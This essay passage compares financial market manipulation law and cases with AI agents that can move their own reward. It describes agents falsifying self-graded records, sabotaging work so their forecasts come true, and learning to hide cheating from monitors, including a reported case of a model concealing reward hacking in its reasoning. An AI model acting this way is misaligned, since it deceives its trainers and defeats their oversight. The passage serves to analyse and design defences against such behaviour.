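An individual's statistics are a hard case for the CFTC's argument because they depend mostly on one person. The CFTC replied that no single act decides a player's total over a game, and that an attempt to change the total would produce detectable patterns. It said attempts by individual tennis and golf players would also produce such patterns. It also listed season-long performance as a favourable feature of a contract.

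Even when the outcome depends on many acts, the same player performs all of them. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether manipulation can be detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a basketball player averages 25 points a game with a standard deviation of 8. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the player will score below 20 in about a quarter of games without trying to lose. Someone who looked only at the scores could not tell whether the player scored low on purpose in one of those games.

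A full season gives much better evidence. If the 82 games are independent, the player's average has only about a 1% chance of falling to 23 or lower by bad luck. The player would have to perform worse in many games to bring it down that far, and coaches would probably notice.

This protection can disappear on the last day. Suppose a contract pays if a player averages at least 25 points, which requires 2,050 points in 82 games, and the player has 2,028 after 81. The player needs 22 points in the final game and can prevent the payout by stopping at 21, a score that would not look suspicious. The season-long contract now depends on one player's conduct in one game, so the CFTC's reason for trusting it no longer applies.

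The player can also push the total down much more reliably than up, since any player can miss a shot on purpose. This suggests that a contract that pays for poor performance needs more caution than one that pays for good performance. Rewarding an agent for improving on the previous month calls for the same caution, because the agent could do badly one month to earn an easy reward the next.

The CFTC said it had looked at surveillance data and known attempts at manipulation before forming its view. This evidence is relevant, but known attempts cannot show how many others went undetected. Manipulation may also be harder to detect in a learning agent, because the proposal relies on comparing a player's performance with "prior play" and training is supposed to change how an agent behaves. A sudden improvement in an agent's sales could mean that it has learned to serve customers or to manipulate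 the result.

### Outcomes an agent is supposed to influence

The idea of determinative capacity applies most directly to agents rewarded for forecasts. Designers don't want these agents to influence the events they forecast at all, so the designers can choose questions on which the agent has almost no such capacity. Next month's rainfall is a good choice, but whether a small company will answer a customer's complaint is a bad one if the agent can write to the company.

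The CFTC made a similar distinction for crime. It thought a contract on a specific crime could encourage someone to commit it, but was less concerned about contracts on crime rates across an area over a long period. Likewise, it is better to ask a forecasting agent how many flights an airport will cancel in a year than whether one particular flight will leave.

An agent rewarded for achieving something, by contrast, needs some power over the outcome. A shop owner who rewards sales can instead ask how much power the agent would have using only methods the owner does not want. Suppose the agent earns a bonus if the shop sells 1,100 items in a month, and sales without any special effort are between 980 and 1,020. If the agent can buy up to 10 items itself, its purchases cannot earn the bonus without a real improvement in sales. If it can buy 200, it can earn the bonus every month without any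 such improvement. Measuring the agent's total influence over sales would not distinguish these cases, because that influence could be large in both.

### False reports and LIBOR

The interest rate benchmark LIBOR shows how easily someone can distort a settlement value that depends on reports. Each bank on a panel estimated daily the interest rate it would have to pay to borrow. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Traders whose contracts depended on LIBOR asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them. Banks also reported low rates during the financial crisis to look healthier than they were. In June 2012 the CFTC ordered Barclays to pay $200 million for false reporting and attempted manipulation.

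Discarding extreme estimates did not solve the problem. Suppose 16 banks submit 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.16%. The average of the middle eight is 5.085%. The bank that would have submitted 5.08% now reports 5.30%. The administrator discards this figure, but the bank has also removed its honest estimate from the middle of the list, and the bank at 5.13% takes its place:

(5.13 − 5.08) / 8 = 0.00625 percentage points

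A trader who receives LIBOR on $10 billion for three months gains about $156,000 from this increase. Amaranth had to sell thousands of futures to lower the price of gas, whereas the bank only had to type a different number. The bank would have gained just as much by reporting 5.14%, which would have looked much less suspicious.

Even proving that a report was false can be difficult. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the Second Circuit overturned the fraud convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders who had asked for favourable LIBOR submissions. Each bank submitted the rate at which it could hypothetically borrow, and the government had not proved that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. If several answers are defensible, a person can choose the most profitable one every day without clearly lying.

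An agent that grades its own work has the same freedom. For example, a customer service agent might record whether it solved each problem, and many calls leave the customer only partly satisfied. An agent that counts all of these as solved will score higher than one that counts half, and a reviewer may find no single entry plainly wrong. The bias would show up only across many entries or in a comparison with the customers' own answers.

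The dollar market has since moved to a benchmark based on actual overnight loans instead of answers to the hypothetical question. A manipulator must now make real trades, which can still distort the rate but cost money and leave records with other parties.

### A single source

Sometimes the person who falsifies a report is not the person who was meant to provide it. In November 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Settlement depended on an online map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. On the night of November 15, someone changed the map to show a Russian advance there. The institute removed the change the next morning and confirmed that the edit was unauthorised. The edit does not by itself prove that the person who made it had placed a bet.

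The CFTC's proposal favours sports contracts that settle on objective, public data, partly because such data leave less room for judgement. In March, its staff had also asked exchanges to assess how well their data sources resist manipulation, as Morrison Foerster note. This additional check is necessary because one person with editing access could change the map the Myrnohrad contract depended on, even though thousands of soldiers determined who held the city.

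A designer therefore has to ask who can decide the event and also who can change the record of it. The answers can be very different:

| | Many independent records | One record |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people, or nobody, can decide the event** | Winner of a televised final | Temperature at one weather station |
| **One person can decide the event** | A word in a televised speech | Attendance at a private dinner |

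A person betting on the temperature can't change the weather but might be able to warm the thermometer used to measure it. A speaker can easily say a particular word on television but would struggle to change every recording afterwards. The private dinner is the worst basis for a reward, because one guest can decide whether to attend and might also provide the only evidence of having done so.

Consulting several sources helps only if they are independent. Five news sites that copy the same map count as one source. If a program resolves forecasts by reading an online encyclopedia and articles based on it, an agent that can edit the encyclopedia may be able to change all the evidence at once.

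Waiting before computing the reward would also have helped with the Myrnohrad map, which was wrong only overnight. A trainer can correct a stored outcome later, but by then the false reward may already have changed the agent.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can also influence an event just by publishing the forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that change the outcome they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

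Suppose an AI system publishes the probability p that a retailer will go bankrupt. Suppliers read the forecast, and the more worried they are, the more of them refuse to deliver on credit. The true probability of bankruptcy is then

q = 0.24 + 0.4p

The system's reward depends on the Brier score, whose expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the forecast, p, is from the event's true probability, q, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. A forecaster normally affects only the first term, but this system affects both.

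| Published forecast | Resulting probability of bankruptcy | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 0.240 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 60% | 48% | 0.264 |

The only accurate forecast is 40%, but a forecast of 20% has the lowest expected penalty. It understates the risk of bankruptcy by 12 percentage points, but it also calms the suppliers, which makes the outcome more predictable. A forecast of 0% has the same expected penalty as the accurate one.

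The effect on training depends on how the trainer uses the outcomes. If the system publishes a forecast of 20% for many similar retailers, about 32% of them will go bankrupt. If the trainer fits the next version to those outcomes, it will forecast 32%, and 36.8% will go bankrupt. Further rounds approach 40%. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like 40% performatively stable, and show that repeated retraining reaches such a point if the world does not respond too strongly to the predictions. An agent that learns by trying different forecasts and comparing its rewards would instead move towards 20%. The difference in penalty is so small that the agent would need thousands of forecasts to detect it, although a widely used system might make that many.

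Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it, as 40% does here. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. They prove that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes.

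Even a guaranteed fixed point may not be what the designer wants, because there can be several. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 10% chance of failing keeps depositors calm, and the chance is then 10%. A forecast of 97% causes a panic, and the chance is then 97%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.03 for the panic. The system gets a better score by causing the panic, and someone who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

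These examples assume that the forecast has a substantial effect, and most forecasts have almost none. A trainer can also keep forecasts secret until the events resolve, which removes the incentive to influence readers during training. But the system then learns from a world in which nobody acts on its forecasts, so they may become less accurate once people start acting on them.

Secrecy does not help if the agent can influence the event in other ways. The Brier score rewards the agent for making the event more certain in either direction, and failure is usually easier to cause than success. For example, hundreds of people may have to do their jobs well for a product to launch on time, but an agent that can delete one important file can cause a delay and forecast it with near certainty.

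## Intent, surveillance and penalties

An exchange could list a contract that is easy to manipulate and rely on the CFTC to punish anyone who manipulates it. A trainer could similarly use a flawed reward and penalise the agent when it cheats. This saves effort on design, but it works only if someone notices the manipulation, can prove it, and imposes a penalty that outweighs the gain. In court, the main obstacle has been proving intent.

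### Proving specific intent

Under the four-part liability test, the CFTC has to prove that a trader intended to cause an artificial price. According to Skadden (2014), one of its commissioners complained that this requirement was so hard to meet that the agency had won only one contested manipulation case in 38 years. That count leaves out settlements, so traders still had some reason to worry about enforcement.

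According to Zwirb's *Court Rules Against CFTC Says Defendants Better Understood Product And Market Values*, the CFTC argued in the DRW litigation that attempted manipulation requires only an intent to affect the price, but lost on that point before one judge and then again before Judge Sullivan.

Courts infer a trader's purpose from conduct and messages because nobody can observe it directly. Anthony DiPlacido, the broker in the electricity case, objected that the CFTC had treated bad trades as enough to prove manipulation, and that this reasoning would make even lawful hedging look manipulative. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit replied that the finding of intent also rested on taped calls and on his unconvincing denials. DiPlacido had arranged for a man named Livingston to use the code words "don't be shy" instead of openly telling DiPlacido to trade at the worst price.

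The same court's *United States v. Phillips* (2025) shows how much messages can matter. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fisher, Hecker and colleagues, 2026) reprints the court's account of the facts. In October 2017 Neil Phillips, who ran a British hedge fund, paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before early January. On December 18 the dollar fell to 12.52 rand and then recovered.

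Shortly after midnight in Britain on December 26, when few people were trading, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars at whatever price buyers were bidding. He said his aim was to "trade thru" 12.50. In less than an hour he sold $725 million, and the rate touched 12.499. Phillips immediately told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price.

The rate soon recovered to 12.545. Even if Phillips had sold every dollar for 12.50 rand and bought them all back at 12.545, he would have lost only about $2.6 million, far less than the $20 million payout. In fact, the rand strengthened two days later and he could sell his rand at a profit.

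An expert witness for Phillips offered an innocent explanation. The option had given the fund a bet on the rand that would end once the option paid out, so Phillips might have been buying rand to replace that bet. A government expert disagreed, and the chats and calls also contradicted the explanation. The jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Without the chats and calls, the jury would have had to choose between two experts' interpretations of the same trades.

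### Fraud and recklessness

The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) explains two rules that the agency wrote after Congress gave it wider powers following the 2008 financial crisis. Rule 180.2 covers price manipulation without fraud, and keeps the four-part test and the requirement of specific intent. Rule 180.1 covers fraud and deceptive schemes. Under this rule, recklessness is enough, and the CFTC doesn't have to show that anyone caused an artificial price or meant to.

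The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct that "departs so far from the standards of ordinary care" that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Suppose a lumber trader wrongly tells a price reporting agency that a sale took place at $440. The rule excuses this if it was an honest mistake, such as misreading an invoice. But a trader who made up the figure to avoid spending ten minutes looking it up was probably reckless, even without any plan to move the price.

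The law firm Clifford Chance objects to the lower standard. Congress copied the language behind Rule 180.1 from securities law, so the firm argues that the CFTC must prove the same state of mind as in securities cases. It also argues that the word "recklessly" in the rule could lead courts to misapply this requirement. The CFTC had said that securities cases would guide it but not control it. Some traders and industry groups had asked it to require specific intent, but the agency thought this would limit the rule too much.

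A recklessness standard makes false statements easier to punish, but helps less against real trades made in the open. Prosecutors have argued that such trades are fraud because they imply something false. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes the difficulty of this approach. In one of its examples, a judge overturned the jury's verdict against Avraham Eisenberg, the trader in the Mango Markets case. Phillips, by contrast, was convicted on the theory that his trades deceived the option's counterparty into paying, and the appeals court saw no need for the jury to find an artificial price.

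*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A legal system can therefore do without an intent requirement, but it then needs another way to protect honest traders who happen to move a price.

### What a trained agent intends

If an AI agent had made Phillips's trades without sending any messages, a court would have had little evidence of intent. The court would also have had to decide whether an agent can intend anything.

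Lawyers distinguish several kinds of intent, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts them to software. Direct intent means acting in order to cause a result. Oblique intent means acting while knowing that the result is virtually certain to follow, as when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money and knows the passengers will die. Ashton expects software to cause more harm as a side effect than on purpose, so oblique intent may matter more for agents.

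*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines direct intent without referring to feelings or consciousness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have removed its reason for acting as it did. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to collect the insurance, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

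To state this more precisely, let U(π) be the reward that an agent expects from its policy π. Let U(π′ | Y) be what it would expect from another policy π′ if the outcomes Y were guaranteed to turn out as they do under π. The agent intends Y if, for some available π′,

U(π) ≤ U(π′ | Y)

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the condition. The last requirement keeps irrelevant side effects out of Y. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is guaranteed.

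The trader in the earlier example lost $2,500 on purchases that added $5,000 to an outside stake, for a net gain of $2,500. If the price had been guaranteed to rise anyway, the trader would have made the full $5,000 by buying nothing, and we can therefore infer that the trader intended the rise.

A miller with no outside stake makes the same purchase and also pays $2,500 extra, but the wheat is worth $5,000 more to the mill than its old price, so the miller's net gain is also $2,500. A miller who bought nothing would gain nothing if the price rose anyway, so the miller doesn't intend the rise.

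Suppose the miller also has the trader's stake, so that the purchase yields $7,500 in all. If either the price rise or the benefit of the wheat were guaranteed, buying nothing would yield only $5,000, so the miller would still buy. If both were guaranteed, buying nothing would yield $10,000, so the miller would not buy. The miller therefore intends both. The definition can be used to find the miller's reasons, but someone still has to decide whether buying for both reasons is manipulation.

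The shop agents raise a similar problem. An agent that gives good service and one that falsely says a jacket is waterproof both intend to increase sales, because their reward depends on sales. The definition becomes useful when we apply it to the steps between the agent's action and the sale. If customers already believed the jacket was waterproof, the second agent would have no reason to lie. It therefore intends the customers' false belief, which the shop owner never wanted.

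### Testing for intent

The definition also suggests a test for intent, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped travelling to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

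The test works on language models too. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it told the user to call for help instead. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed only to guarantee that the user knew how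 to make C-4, but under either explanation it also affected GPT-4 in another way.

Phillips accidentally provided something like this test when the option paid out. If he had been buying rand to replace the option's bet, he would have had a reason to keep buying until he had replaced it, but he stopped within moments. He might have happened to buy the right amount by then, and no court can rerun that night to check. A trainer, however, can run an agent a thousand times with the settlement value fixed and a thousand times with it free to move.

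A more serious objection is that a policy can contain a manipulative strategy that nobody chose, including the agent. Suppose an agent sometimes happened to buy during the last half minute of trading, its reward tended to be higher when it did, and training strengthened the habit. Ashton points out that some reinforcement learning agents never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Such an agent may have no representation of the settlement price, and may keep buying even when the price is guaranteed. The test would then find no intent to raise the price, just as it found that the first CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin it had been rewarded for. But the price would be as distorted as if the agent had planned it. Simulated traders have learned to manipulate prices without anyone instructing them to.

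Ashton describes a resulting gap in responsibility. The owner of such an agent did not intend the manipulation, and the agent cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal person. Without a crime, it is also hard to convict the owner as an accomplice. In a case about an automated trade, a Singapore court looked instead at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program. But that program always gave the same response to the same input, whereas the programmer of a learning agent may have no idea what it will do.

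Recklessness may close part of the gap. A company that has seen its agent manipulate prices in a simulation and then gives it a real trading account would struggle to claim ignorance. In 2011 the CFTC declined to write special requirements for supervising automated trading, but it said it could consider a failure to supervise when deciding whether someone has broken Rule 180.1.

The susceptibility test avoids these questions because it does not depend on what the trader is thinking. An exchange that applies it has to work out how far someone could move the settlement value, what that would cost and how much they might gain. If trading 30 futures contracts during a two-minute settlement window can move the price, the contract is vulnerable both to a trader who intends to manipulate it and to an agent whose trading habits happen to move the price.

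### Surveillance across two markets

Even when intent is easy to prove, someone first has to notice the manipulation. Federal guidance, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 38*, tells exchanges to use automated alerts for unusual prices and volumes, and to be able to reconstruct past trading. For contracts with physical delivery, an exchange has to monitor whether the deliverable supply is adequate and, if the information is available, who owns it.

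Monitoring a cash-settled contract requires a view of both the futures and the reference market, to see whether the traders selling heavily in the reference market would benefit through their futures positions. The guidance therefore requires the exchange to have access to large traders' positions and transactions in the reference market near settlement. FindLaw's *Additional requirements for cash-settled contracts* reproduces the related regulation, under which the exchange must also monitor the price index and check that its method is still appropriate. If the reference market is on another exchange, the exchange listing the contract needs rules or agreements that give it access to its traders' activity there.

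This means that traders whose stake is in a private contract may escape detection. Avista's electricity options and Phillips's currency option were privately negotiated, so monitoring an exchange's own contracts would not have revealed why either trader wanted to move the price. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), exchanges must also keep audit trails and monitor trading in event contracts, and one exchange penalised a video editor for betting on unreleased videos. But an audit trail of bets doesn't record a conversation in which a bettor persuades someone to change the event.

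One part of the task is easier for the trainer of an AI agent, who wrote the reward formula and knows exactly what the agent gains from each outcome. It is harder to find out what the agent did to the reference market. A shop owner needs sales records to detect the agent buying its own goods, customer conversations to detect it lying, and the records of any other account the agent can use.

### When a penalty deters

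Suppose a trader gains g from a manipulation, has a probability p of being caught and successfully prosecuted, and then pays a penalty F. The manipulation is unprofitable on average if

pF > g

In a manipulation case, the CFTC can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million or three times the gain for each violation, whichever is greater. If a trader gains $2 million, the maximum is $6 million. With a 10% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $600,000, and the trader still keeps $1.4 million on average. The manipulation becomes unprofitable on average only if the chance exceeds one in three. For a gain of $50,000, the maximum is $1 million, so a chance of just over 5% is enough. Relative to the gain, the maximum penalty is therefore smallest for large manipulations.

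Actual penalties can be lower than the maximum. George Santos gave up his profits and paid a penalty of about the same amount. These payments alone would deter someone who expected at least a 50% chance of being caught. Phillips paid a $1 million fine for a manipulation that had brought his fund $20 million, but he also spent a month in a Spanish prison. Courts can also order traders to compensate their victims.

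Larger penalties can make up for a low chance of detection only to a point, because a trader cannot pay more than they own. A huge penalty for an offence that is hard to identify may also deter honest people from trading. Phillips could also have reduced his risk simply by saying less to the banker.

### Penalties in training

Training removes some of these limits. A trainer can subtract any amount from the reward, doesn't have to prove anything in court, and can repeat the penalty thousands of times. The penalty can work even if the agent has no information about it, because training weakens whatever behaviour tends to come before a penalty.

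However, an agent can reduce its expected penalty by cheating less or by being caught less, and training will strengthen whichever works better. Suppose an agent can work honestly for a reward of 1.00, cheat openly for 1.20, or hide its cheating for 1.15, the difference being the cost of concealment. The trainer catches 10% of open cheating and 1% of hidden cheating. Subtracting the expected penalty gives these average rewards:

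| Penalty when caught | Honest work | Open cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.99 |

A penalty of 5 makes open cheating a bad choice, but hidden cheating becomes the best policy. The trainer would see far fewer cases of cheating and might conclude that the penalty had worked. A penalty of 16 makes honesty the best policy, provided the agent doesn't find a better way to hide its cheating.

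False alarms can stop a higher penalty from deterring hidden cheating. If the trainer wrongly penalises 2% of honest work, an honest agent is more likely to be penalised than one that hides its cheating. Raising the penalty then increases the advantage of hidden cheating.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for visible signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning, it learned to hide those signs and went on hacking. Like Phillips's chats, the written reasoning was useful evidence, but a model can stop writing down a plan without giving up the behaviour. DiPlacido's code words had much the same effect, though he knew he was concealing something.

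One could reply that the mistake was to penalise signs of cheating instead of the cheating itself. If detection is based on outcomes, the agent cannot escape it by changing what it writes, because customers who were lied to about their jackets will still get wet. Suppose the shop owner phones a random 10% of customers a few weeks after each sale, and this always reveals the lie. Open and hidden cheating then have the same 10% chance of being caught. A penalty of 3 reduces their average rewards to 0.90 and 0.85, and honest work is best again. Even if the owner wrongly penalises 2% of honest sales, honest work still earns the most, at an average of 0.94.

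This reply is right about cases like the jacket, where an independent check can reveal what the agent did. It fails if the manipulation makes the outcome pass the check, as when a forecasting agent deletes a file to cause the launch delay it predicted. Comparing the forecast with the launch date would reveal nothing wrong, however large the penalty. The trainer would have to find out who deleted the file.

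Once the penalty depends on the phone calls, the agent has a reason to manipulate them too, perhaps by offering customers a discount if they say they are satisfied. The owner can make this harder by keeping secret which customers will be called and by asking a factual question, such as whether the jacket leaks. But if the agent can contact every customer with little effort, the phone calls may be as easy to manipulate as the sales.

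## What learning agents do when they can move their reward

An agent that could profit from manipulation may not learn how. It may never try the right sequence of trades, or random price movements may hide the profit when it does. Researchers have studied this mainly in simulated markets, where they know exactly how each trade moves the price and can compare an agent's behaviour with the most profitable strategy. Most of the evidence on language models concerns graders, the people or programs that score a model's work, and does not apply directly to markets.

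### A trader with a stake in a benchmark

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a market in which eleven traders buy and sell one security. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades in a session. Ten of the traders profit only from trading. The eleventh also has an outside stake, which gains or loses 40 for each point the benchmark moves.

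A session lasts 10,000 time steps, and each trader comes to the market about 50 times. On each visit, a trader roughly estimates the security's value, which averages 100,000, and offers to buy or sell one unit at a price that would leave it a random profit of up to 1,000. The manipulator does the same, then shifts its price in the direction that helps its stake. It can choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The researchers simulated each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times and looked for equilibria, in which no trader could do better by switching to another strategy on its list. In every market they examined, the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500.

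The manipulator made less money in the market than it would have by trading normally, because it bought at prices it thought too high or sold at prices it thought too low. Its stake gained more than enough to cover the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a session has 30 trades and the manipulator is the buyer in six of them. It pays 1,500 too much each time, so it loses 9,000. The benchmark rises by

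6 × 1,500 / 30 = 300

and the stake gains 40 × 300 = 12,000, for a net gain of 3,000. With 60 trades in the session, the same purchases would raise the benchmark by only 150. The stake would gain 6,000, less than the manipulator lost.

The 12,000 comes from whoever holds the other side of the benchmark contract, and 9,000 of it goes to the traders who sold to the manipulator. Shearer and colleagues also found that the ten ordinary traders gained from the manipulation, so they had no reason to stop it. The market became less efficient because the manipulator's subsidy led traders to take positions they would not otherwise have wanted. If an AI agent manipulated its reward this way, its trainer would bear the loss, and the people best placed to notice the strange prices would be profiting from them.

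This experiment shows that manipulation can be profitable, but not that an agent would discover it, since the researchers wrote the manipulative strategies. Those strategies also ignored market conditions, so a manipulator that responded to the market might have earned more. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) adds strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to learn from rewards. It reports the same pattern of a loss in the market and a larger gain on the benchmark. Learning a strategy this way is closer to unprompted discovery, although the researchers still gave the manipulator a stake in the benchmark and a market in which its trades could move it. An agent with thousands of other ways to earn its reward might take much longer to discover manipulation.

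### Profit from price movements alone

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* removed the outside stake. Its agent trades for 21 steps and has to start and finish with no holdings, so on average it can profit only from its own effect on the price. An order of v units moves the price permanently by

θ|v|^δ

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale, with θ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1. Because δ is so small, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up twenty times with twenty small purchases, then sell everything in one order that pushes it down little more than once.

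The trader also pays an extra charge on each unit, equal to κ = 0.0003 times the number of units in the order, so larger orders cost more per unit. According to the paper's profit formula, a trader who buys 0.07 units in each of the first 20 steps and sells all 1.4 units in the last step makes about 0.0005 on average. If an order's effect on the price were proportional to its size, every such round trip would lose money at these costs.

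The learning agent had none of this information and observed only the time, its holdings and the current price. It trained on 500 simulated sessions. The researchers compared it with a trader that had the correct formulas but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders before calculating its best strategy. They also calculated two strategies from the true values, one of them limited to one buying speed and one selling speed. The table gives average profits, in ten-thousandths, over 1,000 new sessions. The results for the trader that used estimates are also averaged over 100 repetitions.

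| Method | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True numbers, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| True numbers, any speeds | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning agent, 500 sessions | 11 | 5 | 5 |

With 500 examples each, the learning agent outperformed the estimated model at every level of volatility. The model's losses probably came from trading too much. At low volatility, for example, its estimate of κ was 0.0001, a third of the true value, so it underestimated the cost of large orders. One order of the maximum size, 15 units, costs 0.0675, more than a hundred times the learning agent's average profit. The learning agent traded cautiously, and its profits varied much less than those of any other method.

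With 5,000 orders, the estimated model beat the agent at low volatility but not at medium volatility. At medium volatility, the model's profit differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repetitions, about what chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold. The agent's average profit was small but statistically significant at both volatility levels.

At high volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit, even with the true numbers. The high level was based on the actual volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018, and the medium and low levels were about a sixth and an eighth of the high level. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to manipulate a quiet simulated market from little data, but not that it could do so in a typical real market.

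There is also a problem with the reward. The paper gives the reward for each step as

r = Sv − κv²

where S is the price and v is the number of units bought. A trader who buys pays Sv, so a reward based on cash should subtract this term. With the formula as printed, the agent earns reward simply for buying, and the paper itself uses the formula to explain why the agent bought first. The rules then forced the agent to sell everything in the last step, which completed a profitable manipulation. The researchers also tried the formula with the sign reversed, which matches the cash flow, and the agent sold first. That also makes sense as manipulation in this market, but selling brings in cash immediately, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would do it too.

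A useful control would train the same agent in a market where price effects are proportional to order size and no round trip is profitable. If the agent still bought for 20 steps and then sold, its behaviour in the original market would be weak evidence that it had discovered manipulation.

### Learning to spoof

Some earlier experiments included manipulation among the actions an agent could take, and the agent learned when to use it. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), for example, used reinforcement learning to study spoofing, the placing of misleading orders. Experiments of this kind can show when spoofing is profitable, but they cannot show that an agent would invent it.

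Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, gave their algorithm no such action. It controls a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. At each step, the algorithm can place a small or a large order on either side of the market, accept someone else's price, or wait. Its inputs are the number of shares it holds and whether the order book, the list of outstanding offers, contains more buying or selling interest. Its objective rewards increases in wealth and penalizes holding a large inventory.

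Other traders react to the order book. In April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived about nine times as often when the book was heavy with buy offers as when it was heavy with sell offers (0.525 against 0.060 per second). A market maker that wants to sell can therefore post a large offer to buy, wait for real buyers to arrive, and then offer to sell to them. Together these orders amount to spoofing, even though each is normal by itself.

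Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is sometimes the best strategy if, roughly, an offer to sell is more likely to be filled than an offer to buy when buy orders dominate the order book, and the reverse is true when sell orders dominate. They checked these conditions on six Nasdaq stocks, with the algorithm acting every five seconds, every second or every half-second, and the conditions held in all 18 cases. In simulations based on Amazon shares, one market maker that acted every five seconds started about 25 spoofing sequences in 50 steps.

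The algorithm spoofs less often as the inventory penalty rises, and never spoofs if the penalty is high enough, because a large fake order may be filled and leave the market maker with unwanted shares. A firm would normally set the penalty to control its financial risk, so even a firm that had not considered manipulation could cause its algorithm to start spoofing by lowering the penalty.

The results also expose a gap in the law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing in commodities markets as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade is completed. Cartea and colleagues found that their algorithm sometimes does better if someone accepts its large order, because it can quickly resell the shares to the traders that the order attracted. In one example using Amazon data, it spoofed only under these conditions. An investigator who could establish exactly how such an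 algorithm ranked outcomes would find that it ranked a completed trade above a cancelled order, so its conduct might fall outside the definition even though it misled other traders.

When two such market makers trade together, one can learn to stop spoofing and still benefit from the misleading order book the other creates. In simulations with Cisco shares and decisions every half-second, both algorithms began with four units of inventory. After learning from their interactions, one stopped spoofing completely, while the other still spoofed about 15 times in 50 steps. Someone monitoring each trader separately would have no reason to suspect the one that had stopped.

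For most of these results, the researchers estimated how the market behaves and calculated the best strategy from that, instead of having an algorithm learn by trial and error. They assumed that a good learning algorithm would eventually find the same strategy, but one that learns badly might never spoof. Two algorithms did learn by interacting, starting from calculated values.

The basic model also assumes that a large order always tilts the book in the intended direction. When Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption, their conditions still held for some stocks if the order worked only about half the time. For Cisco and Intel, it had to work roughly 80–96% of the time, depending on how often the algorithm acted. The other traders in the model also never learn to distrust large orders. In a real market, people who lost money by following fake orders would probably start to ignore them,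 which would make spoofing less profitable.

### What a language model already knows

The agents in these simulations could do little except trade, and the researchers knew exactly what each one could gain. A language model with an email account has far more options, so it is harder to list the ways it might move its reward or to calculate which would be most profitable.

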